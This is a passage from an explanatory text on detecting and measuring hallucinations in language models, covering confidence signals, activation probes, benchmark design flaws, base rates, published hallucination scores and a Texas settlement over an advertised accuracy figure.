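A model's token probabilities offer a signal that takes less compute to obtain. The usual measure is the pretraining loss averaged over the tokens of the model's own answer. A high value means the model gave low probabilities to the words it wrote, as it did to "Brandt" in the opening example.

The measure also picks up harmless choices of wording. A model may divide its probability between "the judge held" and "the court ruled" even when both would introduce the same decision. The measure can miss fabrications, too. Once an invented case name such as "Brandt v. Kessel Properties" is in the text, the model can repeat it with high probability, and an average over a long answer may hide the few tokens that had low probability.

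The P(True) method shows the model its answer, asks whether the answer is true, and measures the probability the model gives the token "True". It averaged 0.698 in the *Nature* paper's tests, well below semantic entropy, but seemed to improve with larger models.

A user who can't see any probabilities can ask the chatbot how sure it is. The reply is useful only if it matches the model's accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers measure the mismatch by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error:

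$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b-c_b|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with accuracy $a_b$ and average confidence $c_b$. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high in the first group and matches its accuracy in the second. The first group makes up 0.6 of the answers, so the error is $0.6\times0.2=0.12$.

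A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful detector. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its reported confidence can't show which answers are wrong. A deployer would have to test both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using questions with known answers, preferably similar to those its customers ask. Hedges in a model's wording are a poor substitute for numerical confidence because they barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

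### Reading a model's activations

For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, each layer produces 8,192 of them per token. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a name is invented. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

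$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations at token $i$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They collected about 25,000 answers, most of them long and some about court cases, from five open-weight models. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each item in the long answers and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinated, so they probably misclassified some real but obscure items.

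The labels contained other errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In passages where the researchers had planted errors, the labelling process found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC scores were:

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
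| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with small changes to the model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Every method did worse on long answers than on trivia. The probes' scores fell the least, but only when their training data included long answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

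The probes also worked on other models' text, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC. A deployer that uses a closed model could therefore run that model's answers through an open model and probe the open model instead. This may work less well for the strongest closed models, because all the probes did worse on text from larger models.

These probes test for invented items, so they suit fabrication better than misrepresentation. If the chatbot says the tenant won a real case that the landlord actually won, every name in the sentence may be genuine, and the probes may miss the error.

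Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for products. Their best probe found about 72% of the hallucinated items in Llama 3.3 70B's long answers, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the genuine ones. They also tried stopping the model and substituting "I don't know" whenever a token's score was too high. When this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, it also lost about half of the correct answers.

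Some methods read activations without labelled examples. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) measures how strongly the activations for an answer depend on those for the question, and treats weak dependence as a warning of fabrication. In the paper's tests on six open models, the method did slightly better on average than the best method using repeated answers, and took about half the time.

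### New subjects

Labelled examples help only if the patterns in them carry over to new questions. Obeso and colleagues' probes had not been trained on the medical questions, and they also detected wrong answers in mathematics. But in the *Nature* paper, a simpler classifier did worse on datasets other than the one it was trained on.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a much larger drop. Their probe scored 0.80 on the mixed set of questions it had trained on, but did no better than chance on answers based on retrieved documents (0.52) and on legal questions (0.48). It took 49,164 numbers as input but had only about 400 training examples, so it could easily have learned quirks of one dataset. Obeso and colleagues' far larger and more varied training set probably explains much of their better result. Even so, a deployer shouldn't assume that a probe trained on medical questions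 will work on housing law.

### Errors that a model repeats

A model that always invents the same case is a problem for every method here, and especially for repeated sampling. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked four open models science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. They then tested how well detectors distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges below cover the AUROC scores for all four models and both datasets:

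| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy scored low largely because the researchers kept only errors whose repeated answers agreed. The entropy for those errors was close to zero, so any correct answer with some variation looked more doubtful than the errors. The drop for the other methods is more informative, because their scores didn't include agreement between answers.

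Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, where the same wrong answer recurs, or slightly more. If that continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. They tested models from 2024 with up to 72 billion parameters, so newer ones may differ. The problem certainly affects fabrications, since the invented package names came back every time.

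A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5 14B made. Tan and colleagues ran each answer through a second model and probed that model's activations as well. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised the detection score on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes an older method, SAC3, that rewords the question and also puts it to other models.

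The tenant could do something similar by asking a different company's chatbot whether *Brandt* exists. This works less well when both models learned from the same bad source, as several chatbots apparently did with bixonimania.

### What a detector can learn from true statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector can't, in general, learn to detect hallucinations from true statements alone.

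Their proof starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of these worlds is real, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and can test whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a false statement.

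For example, suppose a court numbers its decisions 1, 2, 3 and so on, in a series that may stop or go on forever, and a chatbot can cite any number. The detector receives only the numbers of real decisions, and so far it has received 1 to 1,000. If the series stops there, a citation of number 1,001 is fabricated, but if it never stops, every number the chatbot cites is real. The detector cannot tell which is the case, because its list fits both.

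If a detector reports an error, it may have to withdraw the report when number 1,001 arrives, but if it waits for proof and the series has ended, it will wait forever. For any rule the detector follows, there is some series, presented in some order, that will leave it permanently wrong or keep it changing its answer forever.

Karbasi and colleagues show in Theorem 2.1 that a detector given true statements can detect fabrication exactly when it could use those statements to work out which world is real. Dana Angluin had earlier shown that few collections of possible worlds allow this.

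Detection becomes possible when the detector is also given examples of errors. In Theorem 2.3, the detector eventually receives every possible statement, each labelled true or false. It only has to check whether the model produces any statement labelled false. In the example, one label marking decision 1,001 as nonexistent is enough to expose the chatbot.

The proofs assume that every statement is clearly true or false, that the labels are all correct, and that the detector has unlimited time and computing power. They also leave out users' questions and treat the model as a set of possible outputs, without probabilities or activations. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out a method that is usually right, and doesn't directly cover semantic entropy, which relies on how often a model gives each answer.

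The positive result is also weaker than it sounds, because its detector eventually receives a label for every false statement, whereas a real probe gets several thousand examples and has to generalise. The detector also decides only whether the model ever errs, so it couldn't tell the tenant whether *Brandt* is real. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

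The practical lesson is to collect examples of false statements, not only more true text. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes this way but had to search the web to label the examples, so a method that needs no source when it runs may still have needed many during training.

### Scores that were too generous

Detectors can appear better than they are if researchers label the test answers badly. Many studies counted an answer as false when it shared too few words with a reference answer. A long, correct answer can fail that test when the reference is only a word or two.

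*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeated such tests using GPT-4o mini to judge whether each answer was correct. Its verdicts agreed with human judgments much better than the word test did. For Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of a measure based on token probabilities fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The AUROC of semantic entropy, the most stable method overall, fell from 0.836 to 0.729. Simple measures of answer length often did as well as the detectors. Length partly predicted which answers would fail the word test, so that test inflated the scores of any detector that favoured short answers.

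Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on six datasets and found a different flaw. Four of the datasets put the text of the correct and false answers into the model's input. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of wording scored 0.98 without using anything from inside the model. Their own probe scored 0.96 on the same dataset, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

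In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, most detectors that didn't use labelled examples scored close to chance. On HaluBench, a dataset without the answers in the input, trained probes reached 0.91, while comparing wording scored 0.77. The researchers state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which contains answers based on retrieved documents, but their results table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how activations vary across ten answers. That method should be tested further before anyone concludes that detection fails on such answers.

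### When fabrications are rare

As with citation checkers, most warnings can be false if few claims are fabricated. Suppose 2% of 1,000 claims are fabricated, and a detector is right 90% of the time on both fabricated and genuine claims:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fabricated claims | 18 | 2 |
| 980 genuine claims | 98 | 882 |

Only 18 of the 116 warnings, about 16%, are correct. If half the claims were fabricated, 90% of the same detector's warnings would be correct. Four of the six datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used are split evenly between true and false answers. AUROC would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

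With the rates Obeso and colleagues measured for their best probe, about 13% of the warnings would be correct. For nine in ten warnings to be correct, a detector that finds 90% of fabrications would have to flag no more than about 0.2% of genuine claims, or two of the 980.

False alarms become more likely as answers get longer. If a detector has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each genuine claim, independently of the others, an accurate answer with 18 claims has an 85% chance of at least one false warning. A chatbot that withheld every flagged answer would withhold most accurate answers of that length.

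The detector can still save a lawyer a lot of work. Looking up the 116 flagged claims would uncover 18 of the 20 fabrications, and only one in 442 of the remaining claims would be fabricated, down from one in 50. But the warnings are much less useful to someone who can't look claims up. A tenant who deleted every flagged claim would lose more than five genuine claims for each fabrication removed, and *Javins* could be among them.

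## Measuring how often models fabricate

A fabrication rate is the number of fabricated items divided by a stated total. A detector judges one answer at a time, while a rate describes a whole system. A housing charity would want to know the rate before it offered a chatbot to tenants. To measure it, the charity would have to settle six things:

| Requirement | The charity's choice |
|---|---|
| Definition | A cited court decision that doesn't exist |
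| Sample of questions | 500 drawn at random from those that tenants sent last year |
| Reference answer | A database of decisions, and a law librarian for any the database lacks |
| Grader | Two law students, who both grade some of the same answers |
| Rule for abstentions | Count them separately |
| Denominator | All 500 questions |

Most published tests depart from the first row of this plan by counting wrong answers rather than fabrications. Unless noted, the rates below are therefore for wrong answers, and the rate of outright invention is probably lower.

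### Graders who agree on the wrong label

A sample can contain faulty questions. Sadi and colleagues put 142 questions to five models. Fourteen of these came from a multiple-choice exam and referred to answer options that the models never saw (as in "Which of the following"), so no model could be expected to answer them.

Graders also make mistakes, so researchers usually have two people grade some of the same answers. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who guess will often agree. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

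$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Sadi and colleagues' two graders agreed on 92.5% of 120 answers. They would have agreed on about 49% by chance, so kappa is 0.853, a high value.

Yet both graders had made the same mistake. They were supposed to record an abstention when a model replied to a vague question by asking what the user meant, but they usually marked the reply as wrong, and did so for all 19 such replies that both of them graded. Sadi and colleagues discovered this in a later audit and changed 247 of 1,420 labels, 238 of them on vague questions. Without the audit, the measured share of vague questions with a wrong answer would have been nearly 70% instead of 34.5%.

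Language models now do much of the grading. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI used a model to check individual claims and reported that people agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. After examining the disagreements, the company concluded that the model was catching errors people had missed. That may be right, but disagreement on one claim in four is large when the aim is to measure an error rate of a few per cent.

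Even a fairly good grader can badly distort a low rate. Suppose 2% of claims are fabricated, and the grader flags a share $d$ of the fabrications and a share $f$ of the genuine claims. If $d$ is 90% and $f$ is 5%, it will flag 1.8% of all claims correctly and 4.9% wrongly, and so report a rate of 6.7%. A researcher who knows $d$ and $f$ can recover the true rate $\pi$ from the reported rate $o$:

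$$\pi=\frac{o-f}{d-f}=\frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.02$$

The correction depends heavily on $f$. If the researcher believed $f$ was 6%, the estimate would fall below 1%.

### One result, several rates

Suppose the charity's 500 questions produce 100 abstentions, 150 answers that cite no case, and 250 answers that cite 600 cases in total. Fifteen of the citations are to cases that don't exist, and these appear in 10 answers.

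| Denominator | Calculation | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 15 of 600 | 2.5% |
| Answers that cite a case | 10 of 250 | 4% |
| All answers | 10 of 400 | 2.5% |
| All questions | 10 of 500 | 2% |

All four rates are correct. A lawyer about to copy one citation needs the first, and a tenant who has just received an answer that cites a case needs the second. The charity can use the last to estimate how many users a year will receive an invented case.

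The best-known hallucination rate in current use has a less obvious denominator. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The formula leaves out right answers. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model was wrong on 37% of the questions. Dividing that 37% by the 43% it didn't answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of 86%. Someone who saw only that figure could easily think that 86 of every 100 answers were false.

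The formula is useful because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. But it can make a small change look large. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. The newer model also answered more questions correctly, so its wrong answers rose only from about 22% to about 24% of all questions.

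| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, of those right or wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 22% | 13% | 25% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% | About 57% |

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 9% of questions in the "neither" column and otherwise stayed the same. Its users would get more right answers and no more wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%, because every response that wasn't right would be wrong.

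This would even lower the model's overall ranking score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in the company's main index and one minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight. Nine more points of accuracy would add 0.9 to the index, and the higher hallucination rate would subtract about 2.1. Few developers will face exactly this situation, but anyone comparing strong models should also look at the share of all questions answered wrongly.

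For long answers, the rate per claim also differs from the rate per answer, as it did for the legal systems that Das and colleagues tested. If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with 20 claims contains no errors is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%.

Errors in real answers tend to come in groups, which leaves more answers free of error than if the same number of errors occurred independently. Four false or unsupported claims in the tenant's answer came from *Brandt v. Kessel Properties* alone. If 20 claims came in five groups of four, each either all true or all false, then with a 2% error rate per claim the chance of an answer with no errors would be $0.98^5$, or about 90%.

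### The main tests

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. They span 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Each model gets one attempt at each question and can't use search or other tools, so the test measures what the model has learned and whether it abstains when it hasn't learned the answer.

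SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers released in 2025, is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA. They removed duplicates and questions with doubtful answers, and evened out the mixture of topics. Its main score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted questions. If $c$ of $N$ questions get a right answer and the model attempts $a$, the score is

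$$F=\frac{2c}{N+a}$$

A model that attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right scores $120/180$, or 0.67. An extra guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, which is 33% in this example. The scoring rule therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards some answers that are probably wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro led at the test's release with 55.6%.

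The FACTS benchmark, from Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle, now has four parts. They test a model's knowledge without tools, its answers to questions that require web search, its answers to questions about images, and its long answers based on a supplied document. In the document part, an answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. It also fails if it avoids the request, which stops a model from scoring well by writing one safe sentence. Several models from different companies judge the answers, because a model may favour text like its own. When the four-part version came out in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%.

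*HalluHard* (2026) is closer to the tenant's situation. It starts conversations from 950 questions about court cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, then continues them with follow-up questions. Models have to cite a source for each factual statement, and the grading software fetches and reads the sources. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, about 30%. Many of the remaining errors were citations to real sources that didn't support the statement, much like the misrepresentations in recent court filings.

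Other new tests grade finished work. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, agents complete 120 private legal tasks, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. In MLCR-AA, models answer 60 questions about long medical records, and a panel of three models checks that each answer is complete and doesn't contradict the record. The contradiction check could miss some fabrications, such as an invented hospital visit that nothing in the record contradicts.

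| Test | What the model receives | When an answer fails | Effect of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | A short question, no tools | It is wrong | None on the net score |
| SimpleQA Verified | A short question, no tools | It is wrong | Costs less than a wrong answer |
| FACTS, document part | A long document and a request | Any claim lacks support, or the answer avoids the request | Counts as a failure |
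| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | A legal task with source files | It misses a requirement or contains a material hallucination | Counts as a failure if the work is incomplete |
| MLCR-AA | Long medical records and a question | It is incomplete or contradicts the record | Counts as a failure |

The tests with documents resemble paid work more closely, but their scores mix fabrication with omissions and poor reasoning, so a low score doesn't show which of these caused it.

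### Current scores

At its maximum effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which means it was wrong on about 12% of the questions. Progress has been fast. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. Version 1.1 is also harder for most models, because the company removed questions that had become too easy.

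Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, so Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's share. But its net score is at most 64, because three settings of Fable hold the top places, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, compared with Fable's 79%. A lawyer who needs a citation might reasonably prefer Gemini, while someone with a casual question might prefer Fable.

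LFM3-1.7B ranks third for hallucination rate, at 8%. Its name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Artificial Analysis generally finds that larger open-weight models are more accurate on this test, so this one probably answers few questions correctly and declines to answer most of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is outside the top three on all of these measures, so its accuracy is at most 77%, its net score at most 64 and its hallucination rate at least 8%. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports complaints from developers that the model hallucinates more. These complaints deserve some attention, but they don't show how often the model hallucinates, because the total number of responses is unknown and a new flagship model attracts many users looking for faults.

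Small differences in these scores mean little. Treating the 3,000 questions as a random sample of possible questions gives Fable's 12% a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points and its net score a margin of about 2.4. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all of them answer the same questions, but the gap between 65 and 64 for two of Fable's settings could easily be luck.

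A score may also reflect answers from more than one model. Anthropic's Fable products can pass a question to another model when a safety filter flags it. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and recorded this in about 8% of tasks across its whole index, many of them scientific questions. The Fable 5.2 scores also come from a setting with this fallback. The combined score is arguably the right measure for users, since they would get the same mixture.

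Developers can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, which can raise its score without making it more reliable. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private to check for this. Across 86 models, the net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points, which is good evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised the public questions.

### Two hundred species that don't exist

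Questions about invented things avoid the problem of finding a reference answer, because the right response is always that the thing is unknown. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, made up 200 names for bacteria, 50 of each kind:

| Kind of name | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | "Amber Field" |
| Invented Latin | *Solispira lumina* |
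| Real genus, invented species | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
| Invented genus, real species name | *Temporibacter coli* |

Researchers asked 57 models released between 2023 and 2025 to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to reply "NA" if the name wasn't real or they had no information. Any answer other than "NA" counted as a hallucination.

The models hallucinated in 3,835 of 11,399 responses, or 33.6%. Rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, with GPT-5 at 2.5% and Grok 4 at 4%. The average is a poor guide to what a user would encounter, because it gives an obscure small model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users.

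Prompt wording made a large difference for at least one model. In an earlier trial, Llama 3 8B claimed knowledge of 98% of the invented species under a short prompt. Adding an instruction to answer "NA" for unknown names lowered the rate only to 97.5%. When the prompt also defined each rating, for example "limited" as fewer than ten scientific articles, the rate fell to 74%.

A rating of "limited" is a false claim of knowledge but contains no invented detail. By the definition used here, the model would fabricate only if it went on to describe the shape or habitat of *Solispira lumina*. Many of the models that failed would presumably have done so if asked, though the test didn't measure this.

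A test that uses only invented names also gives a perfect score to a model that always replies "NA". GPT-5-nano may have succeeded partly because it tends to reply "NA". When Münch and colleagues asked about real species, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4 replied "NA" about twice as often as other models. A fair test of a chatbot for tenants would therefore mix invented cases with real ones, and report both how often the chatbot fabricates answers about the invented cases and how often it fails to answer about the real ones.

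### Test questions and everyday questions

An overall error rate is a weighted average. If a share $w_k$ of questions is of type $k$, and the model is wrong on a share $r_k$ of that type, then

$$r=\sum_k w_k r_k$$

The overall error rate depends on the mix of questions the test's designers chose. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested were wrong on 57.4% of the specialist questions they attempted and 34.0% of the general ones. With the same models, the overall rate would be about 36% if specialist questions made up a tenth of the attempted questions, and about 46% if they made up half.

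Test designers choose hard questions because a question that every model answers correctly can't separate good models from bad ones. When Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions from its test, most models' scores fell although the models stayed the same. Suppose 90% of everyday questions are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 30%. A user would see errors in 3.9% of answers, while the error rate on a test of only the hard questions would be 30%.

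Everyday users can also have the model search the web. For its 2025 GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 with web browsing on, using prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. At least one major factual error appeared in 4.8% of responses, compared with 22% for the older o3. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 was wrong on about 44% of SimpleQA questions. Browsing accounts for part of the gap between the two GPT-5 figures, and OpenAI's figure leaves out minor errors.

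Developers sometimes measure fabrication in cases that users have flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on hallucinations in such cases. These cases come from real use, but they should contain far more errors than ordinary conversations because someone had already noticed a problem in each one. They also leave out any fabrication that the user believed, which is the kind most likely to do harm.

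An earlier OpenAI result gives some idea of how unusual flagged cases are. In March 2026 the company announced that, on prompts where users had flagged errors, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. If errors were independent and both models' answers were equally long, these figures would fit an average of about 1.5 false claims per GPT-5.2 answer on these prompts. Nearly four in five of its answers would then have contained an error, many times the rate for GPT-5 in OpenAI's sample of typical use.

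Tests can also make models look better than they are in practice, because users often ask vaguer questions than those in tests and get longer answers. Müller and colleagues point out that a fixed set of prompts won't match what any particular user asks.

The everyday rate may also understate the tenant's risk. Most legal questions to a chatbot are probably about common matters such as notice periods. A request for a precedent on a precise and unusual set of facts is much more like a hard test question, so the tenant's risk could be several times the average. A deployer that publishes only one overall rate will reassure the users who should be most careful.

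### How many checks a low rate needs

Suppose a company checks $n$ answers and finds no fabrications. The rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent checks is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

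Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Answers checked, with no errors found | Rate that the result supports |
|---|---|
| 100 | Below 3% |
| 1,000 | Below 0.3% |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% |
| 300,000 | Below 0.001% |

One error raises the upper limit on the true error rate to about $4.7/n$. GPT-5-nano made one mistake on 200 invented species, so its true rate could be as high as about 2.4%. GPT-5 made five mistakes, but GPT-5-nano's better result could be due to chance.

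The rule assumes that the checker finds every error. If the checker misses half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$. The rule also assumes that the sample is random, so 300,000 routine answers would not support any conclusion about rare and difficult ones.

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. At least four large hospitals in Texas were using the company's products.

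By the rule of three, supporting the claim would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe hallucinations. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Software could do much of the checking, but then the company would have to show that the software rarely missed a severe error.

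The claimed rate also depends on how "severe" is defined and what the 100,000 refers to. It leaves out every hallucination that the company considered minor. If the rate were one severe hallucination per 100,000 individual statements, and each summary contained 20 statements, there would be roughly one severe hallucination in every 5,000 summaries. A busy hospital could produce 5,000 summaries in a few weeks.

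Paxton announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces paid no fine, denied breaking the law and maintained that its figures were accurate. For five years, the company must explain what any accuracy measure in its marketing means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. The settlement didn't establish the true rate. Its requirements are close to the charity's list, since a hospital can't judge "less than one in 100,000" without knowing what the company counted and how.

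### From a rate to an amount of harm

Even a perfectly measured fabrication rate doesn't show how many people get hurt. For $N$ answers, the expected number of harmed users is

$$N\times P(F)\times P(R\mid F)\times P(H\mid F,R)$$

Here $P(F)$ is the chance that an answer contains a fabrication, $P(R\mid F)$ is the chance that the user relies on it, and $P(H\mid F,R)$ is the chance that this reliance causes harm. The table applies the formula to a million answers from a legal chatbot. All the numbers are invented:

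| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a fabrication | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Users who rely on it | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Of those, users harmed | 0.1% | 5% | 20% |
| Harmed users per million answers | 1 | 300 | 4,800 |

The fabrication rate varies by a factor of 4 in this table, reliance by a factor of 6, and the chance of harm by a factor of 200. If those ranges are roughly right, a more precise fabrication rate would hardly narrow the final estimate. It would still help compare two chatbots with the same users, because the other factors might then be similar.

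Multiplying the average fabrication rate by the average reliance rate can also give the wrong answer, because users may be least able to spot errors on the topics where models make the most. Suppose half the questions are about familiar law, where 0.2% of answers contain a fabrication and users rely on 20% of those fabrications, and half are about obscure law, where the rates are 3.8% and 60%. The averages are 2% and 40%, and their product is 0.8%, but users would actually rely on a fabrication in about 1.2% of answers.

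The chance of harm is the least known of the three factors. Testers can measure fabrication by asking more questions, and experiments on wrong advice give a rough idea of reliance, though people in a study risk little by trusting a wrong answer. But no study has followed a representative group of users who relied on fabricated answers to see how many were harmed. Incident databases can't provide that figure, because they leave out almost everyone who relied on a fabrication and came to no harm.

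A deployer could get a much better estimate by checking a random sample of past answers and asking the users who received a fabrication what they did with it. Some users would first learn of the error this way, perhaps early enough to correct a court filing.
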